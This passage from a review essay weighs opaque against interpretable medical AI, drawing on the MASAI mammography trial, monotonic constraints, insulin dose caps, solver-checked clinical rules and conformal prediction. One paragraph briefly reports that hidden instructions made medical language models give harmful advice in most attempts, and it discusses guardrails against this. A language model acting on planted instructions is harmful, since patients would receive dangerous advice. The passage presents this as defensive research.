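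The leading example is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0, a deep-learning system. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.

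A computer assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the group. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. The software separately flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call the women in this group back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

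The investigators planned a safety check after 80,000 women, with a minimum acceptable detection rate of 3 cancers per 1,000. The AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection and workload results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for those three measures.

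| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

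Screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers, with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. But a higher detection rate isn't always good for patients, because some tumours would never have caused symptoms. Finding these tumours is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. If dangerous cancers had been missed more often because only one radiologist read most of the images, the interval-cancer rate should have risen. The investigators decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit, so AI-supported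 reading met the trial's criterion. However, the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The sensitivity figures count interval cancers as missed. Based on the published rates, there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, in the AI group and 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, in the other. Most of this gain comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If some of those were harmless, the higher sensitivity overstates the benefit.

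Experts differ on how likely that is. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers suggest a benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, with three in each group. Sánchez is more cautious and points out that neither overdiagnosis nor breast cancer deaths were trial endpoints, so the effect on either is unknown.

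MASAI is strong evidence that an opaque model can improve screening. It can't establish that opacity has no downside, because no group used an interpretable model. The result also reflects the combined work of the software and the radiologists. A radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women the software flagged as extra high risk. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments for and against requiring explainability, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. The software in MASAI was not autonomous, since it never made the final decision.

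Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients. Real-time computer-aided detection raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

### Whether a model is like a drug

Babic and colleagues note that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. These doctors trust a drug because the FDA has approved it and other experts continue to scrutinise it, and they could trust a model for the same reasons.

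The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an aspirin tablet has the same chemical composition in every hospital and every year, while a model can perform worse when its input data differ from the data it was developed on (distribution shift). Changes in record-keeping can cause this, as can new equipment. For example, if a hospital starts recording a diagnosis code on admission instead of at discharge, the data available to a risk model on a patient's first day change. MASAI's results may not hold elsewhere, because the trial used one manufacturer's mammography equipment and one AI vendor, within a Swedish programme that already called back few women.

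The vendor may also change the model itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore looks like an improvement for cancers found at screening and makes little difference for interval cancers. But in MASAI, a score of 10 determined whether a second radiologist read the images, so a hospital that follows the trial's procedure with version 2.1 may change which women get a second reading. The trial's results don't directly cover that change.

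Some models could continue learning after installation. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) includes joint work with Robert Sparrow on how the performance of such systems varies over time and between sites. Two hospitals that buy the same product could be using models that behave differently a year later. One hospital would then learn less from a trial of the model at the other than it would from a drug trial there.

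Supporters of testing reply that trials followed by monitoring can deal with these changes. London already wants developers to find the conditions under which a model becomes inaccurate, test the model on varied datasets, state its approved uses as a drug label does, and keep auditing it in use. Drugs also need monitoring, because patients in ordinary care differ from those in trials. If a new scanner doubled the number of women called back, a clinic that tracked its recall rate would notice quickly.

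This reply is convincing for common problems, provided that someone does the monitoring. It is a weaker defence of the products now on sale. Mangalam and Kiyono note that regulators have cleared many devices on the basis of past records from a single site. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in use that had an AUROC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. London would trust a well-tested opaque model, but many opaque models have not yet met that standard.

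### Rare cases

Monitoring works poorly for failures that affect few patients. Even MASAI was too small to settle some questions about types of cancer. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the standard group, although they found more cancers overall with AI. Lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram, so software might miss them. But the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23, which is compatible with a serious weakness or with none. If the true rates matched those observed, a trial would need about 350,000 women in each group, nearly seven times as many as in MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

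Singling out lobular cancer as proof of a fault would be unfair, because with so many subtypes, some comparisons will look bad by chance. Other comparisons favoured AI. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, in the AI group and 6 in the standard group.

A trial may contain no examples of rarer problems. If an unusual image feature made the software fail for one woman in 50,000, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 53,043 women in the AI group had it. If one did, the failure would look like an ordinary missed cancer. In a programme that screens a million women, the same fault would affect about 20 of them.

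Rare drug side effects raise the same difficulty, since doctors often discover them only after years of use. But the drug stays the same throughout those years. If a vendor updates its model every year, reports of a rare failure may concern a version that hospitals no longer use, and it is unclear whether the new version has the same fault.

Supporters of testing have a good answer for rare cases that someone has thought of, which is to test them directly. Researchers can collect several hundred past mammograms with lobular cancer and run the software on them, which is much cheaper than a larger trial. Hernström and colleagues cite one such study, on a dataset enriched with cancers, that did not support the suspicion that the software tends to give lobular cancers low risk scores. An interpretable model would not obviously have answered this question better, since much of the calculation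 in even a partly readable image network is hidden.

Targeted tests can't cover cases nobody has thought of. The pneumonia researchers had no reason to test asthma patients separately until they saw the rule. Mangalam and Kiyono's objection is strongest here. They warn that validation alone leaves medicine with methods that "work until they fail" and whose failures are hard to diagnose. A doctor may notice that a risk score ignores pregnancy before any pregnant patient comes to harm, but only if the score is short enough to read and the doctor looks.

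Mangalam and Kiyono also suggest a partial remedy for uninterpretable models. A hospital can probe a model by changing its inputs, for example by lowering a patient's lactate to see whether the predicted risk of sepsis falls. Babic and colleagues, who are much less worried about opacity, similarly suggest letting users request outputs for altered inputs. Probing can show how a model's output for a given patient changes without explaining why, but someone still has to choose which inputs to change.

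### The cost of withholding an accurate model

Refusing to use an opaque model can harm patients too. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that their benefits outweigh the diagnoses they miss. At MASAI's detection rates, screening 100,000 women finds about 640 cancers with AI support and about 500 without it. A health service that waited for an explanation of the software would miss about 140 earlier diagnoses for every 100,000 women screened.

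Some of these 140 women would receive a diagnosis at a later screening while the cancer was still treatable, and some of the tumours might never have caused harm. We can't tell from MASAI how many deaths AI-supported reading prevents, if any. But the delay would also take up radiologists' time. Radiologists in the AI group did 48,444 fewer readings, and many countries have too few breast radiologists. The time saved could go to patients who need further tests.

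Doctors may also underestimate these drawbacks. In a 2018 column, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London writes that professionals routinely overrate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them. This is a reason to distrust unaided judgement, but not specifically to prefer opaque models, since many of the statistical methods that have outperformed doctors are simple formulas.

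The argument that requiring interpretable models would harm patients therefore applies only when the opaque model is better than the realistic alternatives. In MASAI, the alternative was a second radiologist, and the opaque model did better on detection. For a sepsis score based on laboratory results, the alternative might be a GAM that is just as accurate, and requiring it would then not harm patients.

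In a reply to London that forms a chapter of Hatherley's thesis, Hatherley, Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and may be right to. If doctors ignore the black box or misread its output, patients could do better with the less accurate model. London's standard allows for this, because a trial that compares the two models as doctors use them would also measure the effect of doctors' distrust.

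## Medical constraints built into a model or placed around it

The third position accepts a black box as long as medical constraints bind the model itself or limit what its outputs can do. Developers can build a constraint into the model during training or have a separate program check each output. A trial measures how often a model was right for the patients who took part, while a rule that the model cannot break applies to every patient, including those with combinations of findings that no trial contained.

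A model can use medical knowledge without being constrained by it. *NEURO-GUARD* (Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) turns guidelines on diabetic eye disease into code that checks retinal photographs for bleeding and other signs, and trains a classifier on the results. A second classifier, an ordinary neural network, takes the photograph itself as input. The system uses the answer from whichever classifier is more confident. The guidelines may well improve accuracy, but the system can still contradict them when the neural network is the more confident of the two.

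### Building an order into boosted trees

XGBoost, a widely used program for tabular data, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence. Each tree corrects some of the error the earlier trees left, and the prediction comes from the sum of their outputs. Few people could follow such a sum, but it is easy to make monotone.

To grow a tree, the program tries many ways of splitting a group of patients in two, for example into stage 2 or below and stage 3 or above. It calculates the best output for each side and keeps the split that reduces the error most. If a developer requires that predicted survival never rise with cancer stage, the program rejects any split on stage that would give the higher-stage side a higher survival output, however much it would reduce the error. This prevents the tree from learning that survival rises with stage just because a few stage 3 patients in the training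 data happened to outlive similar stage 2 patients.

Later splits could still produce the wrong order. Suppose an acceptable split gives an output of 0.6 to the lower stages and 0.2 to the higher ones. If the program then split both sides by age, older patients might end up with 0.1 on the lower-stage side and 0.5 on the higher-stage side. XGBoost prevents this by setting a boundary at 0.4, halfway between the two original outputs. Later outputs on the lower-stage side must stay at or above the boundary, and those on the higher-stage side must stay at or below it. Every tree therefore satisfies the rule for every possible patient, and so does the sum of the trees, so nobody has to check the finished model for violations.

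### Checking a neural network after training

Developers can make a neural network monotone by forbidding negative weights, but this also rules out many useful monotone functions. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that trains an ordinary network and then searches for any input at which the slope has the wrong sign.

A toy example shows what the search looks for. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and otherwise output zero, known as ReLU units. This hypothetical network has two of them and predicts the risk of death from cancer stage *s*, between 0 and 3, and a blood marker *m*, between 0 and 1:

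risk = 0.10 × max(0, s) − 0.15 × max(0, s + 2m − 4)

While the second unit outputs zero, each extra stage adds 10 percentage points of risk. Once s + 2m exceeds 4, the second unit switches on and subtracts 15 points per stage, so each extra stage now lowers the risk by 5 points. This never happens for a patient with a marker of 0, so a plot of that patient's risk against stage looks sensible. For a patient with a marker of 1, the predicted risk falls from 20% at stage 2 to 15% at stage 3.

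In larger networks, too, the slope at any point depends only on which units are switched on. Liu and colleagues represent each unit as a yes-or-no variable, add inequalities that tie it to the inputs, and use an optimisation program to find the lowest slope in the permitted range. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotone throughout that range. The program can stop before finding the exact minimum if it has shown that the slope can't fall below zero. During training, the researchers penalise wrong-sign slopes at 1,024 randomly chosen inputs per step. If the finished network fails the check, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again.

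On four datasets, the resulting networks were at least as accurate as other monotone models. One task was to predict chest disease from an X-ray and four columns of patient data. The certified network was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for monotone XGBoost, but only the network's training also adjusted the layers that process the X-ray. With those layers fixed, the network's accuracy was 62.3%.

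The check took under four seconds for 100 units on a 48-core computer, but Liu and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical with around 1,000 yes-or-no variables. They divide deeper networks into two-layer blocks and require each block to be monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but it's stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotone even when some of its blocks aren't.

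Better software is unlikely to remove the difficulty fully. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, and so as hard as certifying that small input changes don't change the output (the subject of a later section). Once someone finds two patients for whom the network breaks the rule, the violation is easy to confirm. But no known method can always prove in a reasonable time that no such pair exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method is possible.

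The proof starts from the puzzle of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. Wurm builds a network *g* that outputs zero everywhere if the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. He then adds an input *t*, between 0 and 1, and a final unit that computes max(0, g − t). Raising *t* changes nothing if *g* is always zero, but it lowers the output wherever *g* is positive, so in that case the network isn't monotone in *t*. A fast monotonicity checker would therefore solve these puzzles fast, which nobody knows how to do. Wurm acknowledges that earlier work had established the result for ReLU networks. His construction extends it to other kinds of network, some of which are even harder to check.

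This result concerns the worst case, and the networks of Liu and colleagues show that small networks can be manageable. The result still favours methods such as constrained trees, which are monotone by construction and need no search. Wurm calls that design response "the reasonable one".

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, correct a network's predictions one patient at a time instead of checking the whole network. The toy patient at stage 3 with a marker of 1 has a predicted risk of 15%. A solver searches for a lower stage at which the same patient would have a higher predicted risk. It finds stage 2, with 20%, so the system reports 20% instead of 15%. Sivaraman and colleagues prove that predictions corrected this way are monotone whatever the underlying network. The search is much smaller than a check of the whole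 network because it changes only one patient's constrained inputs. On a car dataset, it added a few seconds to each prediction, while a search for the worst violation over all pairs of inputs took 48 minutes. On a heart-disease dataset, accuracy stayed at 85%.

The system could also have lowered the stage 2 prediction to 15%. Both corrections satisfy the rule, but the rule doesn't determine which is closer to the truth. Sivaraman and colleagues choose the one that fits the training data better. A cancer clinic might prefer the higher figure for safety, and someone would have to make that decision explicitly.

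### The Stanford prostate cancer study

Adding rules to a model could make it less accurate. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large set of US cancer records in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They selected 85,432 patients who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiotherapy. The task was to predict from 23 inputs whether each patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% were. The researchers had to leave out patients who were alive at last contact but whose follow-up ended before ten years, and the remaining group was somewhat healthier than the patients in the full database.

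Models without constraints learned some strange patterns. An XGBoost model trained on 68,345 patients predicted survival that went up and down as tumour stage increased. Its predictions also went up and down with increasing prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein, and secondary Gleason pattern, a grade for how abnormal the cancer cells look. These reversals also appeared in ranges with plenty of patients, so a shortage of data can't fully explain them. A neural network trained on the same data produced a different wrong curve for stage.

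Vallon and colleagues decided which rules to impose by surveying five clinicians on how an increase in each input would affect a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the inputs that a majority expected to always affect survival in the same direction, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. Nine inputs remained, all of which should only lower predicted survival as they rise: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, PSA and the two Gleason patterns. They then trained XGBoost models with and without these nine constraints.

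| Training patients | Effect of the constraints on test performance |
| --- | --- |
| 100 and 200 | Better with constraints |
| 300 to 8,000 | No clear difference |
| 68,345 (one pair of models) | AUROC of 0.77 with and without constraints |
| 100 to 8,000, with all nine rules reversed | Significantly worse at every size |

For each training size up to 8,000, the comparison used 300 random samples of patients. Constraints probably helped in the smallest samples because they supplied knowledge that 100 or 200 records couldn't. The last row comes from a test in which the researchers forced predicted survival to rise with age, stage and the other inputs. Its poor results show that some constraints make a model's predictions worse.

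The constrained and unconstrained models were equally accurate but made different predictions. The average difference between their predictions shrank as the training data grew, then levelled off above zero. Some patients would get noticeably different survival estimates from two models that perform equally well on a test set. This is the Rashomon effect again, and here the constraints are a way to choose among the good models. Test performance alone gives no reason to prefer either one, but a doctor would easily choose the constrained model, because with the other they might have to explain to a patient why a later stage would have meant a better prognosis.

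The study didn't test whether constraints improve treatment or outcomes. It checked for violations using plots that average predictions over all the test patients, and an average can fall smoothly while the prediction for some patients rises, as with the marker in the toy network. The unconstrained models may therefore have broken the rules more often than the plots show. This problem doesn't affect the constrained trees, which are guaranteed to follow the rules for every patient.

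Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) argue in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* that larger models and datasets won't make such rules unnecessary if the training data contain even a small systematic bias. They prove this for a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. More data and more units help this network reproduce the bias along with everything else in the data. It is uncertain whether the proof carries over to the networks hospitals use, but the mechanism is plausible, because collecting more records with the same bias doesn't remove it.

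### Whether clinicians could tell the models apart

Vallon and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with six clinicians. For each of 36 patients, a clinician saw two bar charts, one from the constrained model and one from the unconstrained model, in random left-right order. The charts used SHAP, the post hoc method described earlier, to show the five inputs that mattered most to each prediction and whether they raised or lowered it. The clinician, who had not been told how the models differed, chose the prediction they thought was better and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Before the experiment, the clinicians watched a ten-minute training video and answered ten questions to check that they understood the charts.

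The clinicians chose the constrained model for 47.7% of the 216 patients (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were no more confident when they chose it, with an average rating of 2.62 compared with 2.65 for the other model. The researchers had made the task easier than usual by picking pairs of models that differed a lot and including extra patients for whom the difference was large.

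They also emphasise that the further apart the two charts were for a patient, the more often the clinician chose the constrained model (p = 0.031). Each additional unit of distance multiplied the odds of that choice by about 1.34. They take this as first evidence that clinicians' preferences could one day help train such models. This evidence is thin because only one clinician saw each patient and all the models were trained on sets of 400.

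A chart for one patient may be the wrong tool for checking monotonicity, which is a relation between predictions, such as a patient's predicted survival at stage 2 and at stage 3. A chart that explains only the stage 3 prediction can't show whether it is higher than the stage 2 prediction would have been. The survey of five clinicians was much more productive than the experiment with six because it asked for the rule directly.

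### Hard limits on a dose

Constraining the shape of a model's curves doesn't limit the numbers it can produce. When a machine acts on its own output, as in automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, designers can limit the action instead. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. A fixed maximum dose in the pump works the same way whether the controller is a simple formula or a neural network.

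Suppose the maximum dose is 0.2 units of insulin every five minutes. If a faulty controller requests 5 units, the patient gets 0.2. The limit prevents this overdose even if no one understands the controller. But it still allows 2.4 units an hour, so a patient who needs 1 unit an hour could receive 4.2 units too many in three hours. If each unit lowers their glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the excess would eventually lower it by about 10 mmol/L, which could be fatal. A cap on single doses must therefore be combined with a cap on the total insulin still active in the body and a rule that stops delivery when glucose is low.

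Even then, the caps deal with only one kind of error and can't help a patient whose controller delivers too little insulin. If the sensor reads too high, a dose within every limit may still be wrong. A cap tight enough to rule out any harmful overdose would also leave some patients undertreated after a large meal. Hard limits make an opaque controller's worst errors less dangerous, but how well it treats patients within those limits still has to be tested.

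### Proofs about the rules around a language model

Language models are harder to limit because their output is text, and because other people can manipulate them with text. Zheng, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, cite a study in which hidden instructions led medical language models to give harmful advice in 94.4% of attempts. They propose a separate program, which nobody has yet built, to compare every recommendation with explicit rules before a doctor sees it. In their example, a model suggests cetuximab for a patient with advanced bowel cancer whose tumour has an activating mutation in the KRAS gene, for which the drug is contraindicated. The program finds the forbidden combination, replaces the recommendation with a warning, and records what happened.

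No practical method can prove what a large language model will write, but the rules around it form a much smaller program. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint from employees of the US care provider Waymark that has not had peer review, tests whether a solver can prove such rules safe. One example is guidance on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy. A sustained systolic pressure of 160 or more, or a diastolic pressure of 110 or more, requires urgent treatment. The solver takes the hospital's coded rules and looks for a patient who meets either condition but whom the rules leave untreated. There are three possible results:

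- No such patient can exist, which proves that the rules have the required property for every possible input.
- The solver finds one, and staff can run that patient through the rules to confirm the fault.
- The solver runs out of time, and the system reports that it doesn't know.

The third result matters because counting an unfinished search as a pass would make the proof worthless. An early version of the preprint's software briefly did this, until the researchers' checks caught the error.

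They compared the solver with other methods on 832 sets of rules, of which 612 contained a fault.

| Method | Faults found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Average time per rule set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| 1,000 random test cases | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |
| Frontier language model (GPT-5.5) | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Small open language model (Qwen3-8B) | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |

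Random testing missed faults that appear only when many conditions occur together. A fault that requires twelve yes-or-no conditions affects one input in 4,096, so 1,000 random tests have about a 22% chance of finding it. Other faults took several visits to appear. For example, the rules marked a patient's documented need for housing or food support as closed though nobody had addressed it. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the rule sets and found 16 of the 20 faults by majority vote. They too did worst on the faults with the most conditions.

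The frontier language model found every fault, but only the solver gives certainty about inputs that nobody tried. That certainty matters more for a rule set that will run on millions of patients than for one that a hospital will use a few times. The comparison also favours the solver, because the researchers wrote most of the rule sets themselves, with inputs simple enough for a solver to handle. Real hospital rules are larger and include exact doses and times.

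More importantly, the proof covers the rules but not the language model that supplies their inputs. If a pregnant patient's notes give her blood pressure as 150/112 and the model reads it as 150/102, the rules will work exactly as proven and leave her untreated. The proof also doesn't cover any free-text advice from the model that the rules don't check.

### Sending uncertain cases to a clinician

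Another constraint around the model restricts when it may answer on its own. *Conformal prediction* provides a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee, so the hospital doesn't have to guess one. It works with any model, however opaque, and needs only a set of past cases that have known answers and were not used in training.

Suppose a hospital has 999 such calibration cases and accepts an error rate of 10%. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The hospital uses the 900th smallest score as its threshold.

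The number 900 follows from a formula that Overman and colleagues give for a more general method. If *k* of the *n* calibration scores lie above the threshold, and the largest possible loss is 1, the method requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

With n = 999, at most 99 scores can lie above the threshold, which leaves 900 at or below it. The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the new patient, whose score nobody knows yet. If the new patient resembles the calibration patients, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 900.

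If the 900th score is 0.72, then for each new patient the system lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.28. If the model gives pneumonia 85% and heart failure 10%, the list contains only pneumonia, and the system reports it. If the model gives pneumonia 45% and heart failure 40%, the list contains both, and the system passes the patient to a clinician. It also passes the patient to a clinician if no diagnosis reaches 28%.

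The list is guaranteed to include the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average. This average is over possible sets of calibration cases as well as patients, so a hospital with an unlucky set could fall below 90%. The rate can also be much lower among patients with a rare disease, because the 90% applies to patients overall.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among cases the system answers alone, which matter most here. If the list contains a single diagnosis for 400 of 1,000 patients, and all 100 errors fall among them, the system is wrong for a quarter of the patients whom no clinician checks, and the guarantee still holds. A hospital that wants to limit unsupervised errors has to measure and control the error rate in those cases.

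All of this assumes that new patients resemble the calibration cases. More exactly, it assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. The ward monitor described earlier relies on much the same assumption, and any distribution shift can break it. The model may then assign high confidence to wrong diagnoses, and the system will report single diagnoses when it should defer.

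Overman and colleagues apply the same idea to monotonicity. They widen a trained model's predictions into a band that is likely to contain a nearly monotone function. This is useful for a hospital that bought a model and can't retrain it, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one constrained trees provide. A doctor who reads only the model's central prediction has no assurance that it is monotone.

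### When the specification is wrong

Every guarantee in this section concerns a rule that someone wrote, and *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* shows how easily a mistake can enter such a rule. The researchers deliberately replaced "or" with "and" in one version of the pregnancy rules, so that urgent treatment required both pressures to be in the severe range. The solver produced an example of a patient with only one severe reading whom the rules left untreated. In a similar test on a guideline for young infants with fever, the researchers left out one blood marker. The solver produced an example of a 22-day-old baby with a high neutrophil count whom the faulty rules would have sent home.

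The solver could find these errors because the researchers had stated the safety property separately and correctly. If the same person had misread the guideline and written "and" in both the rules and the property, the solver would have proved the faulty rules safe. Having different people write the rules and the property reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if both misunderstand the medicine.

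A medically mistaken constraint can look reasonable. The heart-disease model of Sivaraman and colleagues must predict a higher risk as resting blood pressure rises. This rule is sensible for chronic heart disease, but it would be dangerous in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, where very low blood pressure is a sign of shock. Potassium poses a similar problem because both low and high levels in the blood can stop the heart. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, a developer requires that predicted risk never fall as potassium rises.

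| Potassium | Patients | Deaths | Observed risk | Risk under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 100 | 12 | 12% | 3.1% |
| Normal | 9,500 | 285 | 3% | 3.1% |
| High | 400 | 60 | 15% | 15% |

The rule doesn't allow the model to predict a higher risk for the low-potassium group than for the normal group. The best fit under this rule gives both groups the same risk, 3.1% (297 deaths among 9,600 patients), which is a quarter of the true risk for patients with low potassium. A monotonicity checker would still correctly certify that the model follows the rule.

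Testing might not reveal the problem either. Performance fell clearly when Vallon and colleagues reversed nine rules at once, but here the AUROC falls only from 0.579 to 0.566 because the rule affects just 1% of patients. The difference would probably be even smaller in a model with twenty other inputs. Developers can fix the problem by replacing the rule with one that never lets predicted risk fall as potassium moves further from the normal range in either direction. They can impose this by giving the model two inputs, one for the distance below the range and one for the distance above it. But someone first has to notice that the original rule is wrong. A plot of the potassium curve would make that much easier, so constraints don't entirely replace interpretability.

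Some rules treat the amount of care a patient receives as a sign of illness. In the chest X-ray task, Liu and colleagues required that the predicted risk of disease never fall as the number of follow-up examinations rises. Sick patients tend to have more follow-ups, but so do patients whose doctors are checking that they have stayed well. As in the asthma case, data that seem to describe the disease may instead reflect the care patients received.

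Rules can also leave gaps. In the prostate study, 30% of patients had no recorded tumour stage. The constraint compares one recorded stage with another, so it doesn't restrict what the model predicts for patients without one. A model could learn to treat a missing stage as a good sign and still satisfy all nine rules. One of the triage properties in the Waymark preprint covers this kind of case by requiring that marking an important fact as unknown never lowers a patient's assigned urgency.

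Zheng and colleagues respond to the objection that guidelines are not code because they contain exceptions and passages that depend on judgement. They propose enforcing only the near-certain parts, such as the ban on cetuximab for patients with a KRAS mutation. Other guidance would become soft rules that a doctor can override by signing and giving a reason. They would also test each coded guideline on past patients to measure how often it blocks appropriate treatment or permits dangerous treatment.

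This division is sensible, but it limits what advocates of the third position can promise. The firmest rules cover only a small part of medicine, and elsewhere the safeguard depends on whether doctors heed the warnings. Zheng and colleagues report that doctors override about 90% of drug-interaction alerts that aren't tailored to the patient. But in a randomised trial in intensive care, alerts that took account of the patient's record reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations.

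## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Rudin claims that an interpretable model as accurate as the black box often exists, while London warns that a general preference for simpler models would mean fewer correct diagnoses for patients. Both could be right, because the loss in accuracy depends on the type of data. On tabular clinical data, the best interpretable models usually have an AUROC within about 0.01 of the best opaque ones. Matching the accuracy of opaque networks is much harder on images and free text, where the interpretable designs that come closest are only partly readable.

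### Tables of patient data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on twenty benchmark tables. They tested many settings for every model, for a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. A GAM therefore doesn't have to be less accurate than a black box, though it may not match the best one on every table.

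Studies of hospital records give a better idea of the size of the gap. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2025) used a large public database of intensive-care stays to predict deaths and length of stay. Its GAMs had AUROCs 0.002 to 0.009 lower than those of the best opaque models. The GAMs remained competitive when they used only 2.2% of the available patient features, few enough for a doctor to check.

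Many recent comparisons use a GAM called the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which *InterpretML* (2019) describes. Like Caruana's pneumonia model, it is a sum of curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs of inputs. The program builds each curve from many small corrections, cycling through the inputs one at a time. The corrections are so small that the order of the inputs makes no difference.

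*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well an EBM and nine other models identified people who had ever had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to a US health survey. The researchers trained every model on several sets of inputs. The table gives the AUROCs of six models on three of those sets.

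| Model | All 39 inputs | 37 inputs | 15 self-reported inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.819 |
| EBM (interpretable) | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.823 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.818 |
| XGBoost | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| Neural network | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| TabICL (pretrained network for tables) | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |

The researchers decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.005, and the EBM stayed within that limit against all nine other models on every set of inputs. Its largest deficit on the 37 inputs was 0.001. Even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model.

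This result may understate how much accuracy interpretable models give up. Survey respondents reported heart attacks that doctors had already diagnosed, so the models identify past events instead of predicting new ones. Survey answers are also much simpler than two days of readings from an intensive-care monitor, so there are fewer patterns for a complicated model to find.

Opaque models keep improving, so an old comparison could understate the accuracy gap. One recent advance is the tabular foundation model, a network trained once on a huge variety of tables. It can then make predictions on a new table without further training, using the table's known cases as examples. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN, a leading model of this kind, with twelve established methods on twelve clinical tasks, with between 788 and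 139,528 patients each. TabPFN beat the best established method on only two tasks, and most AUROC differences were within 0.02 in either direction. It also took 5.5 times as long to run at the median.

The TabPFN study compares new methods with old ones rather than opaque methods with interpretable ones. It therefore shows that the newest networks are not far more accurate than older methods on clinical tables, but it doesn't show that a GAM would have been about as accurate on all twelve tasks. Bin Tareaf's survey does compare interpretable and opaque methods, and in it the EBM scored 0.0035 higher than TabPFN, which was given only samples of the training data.

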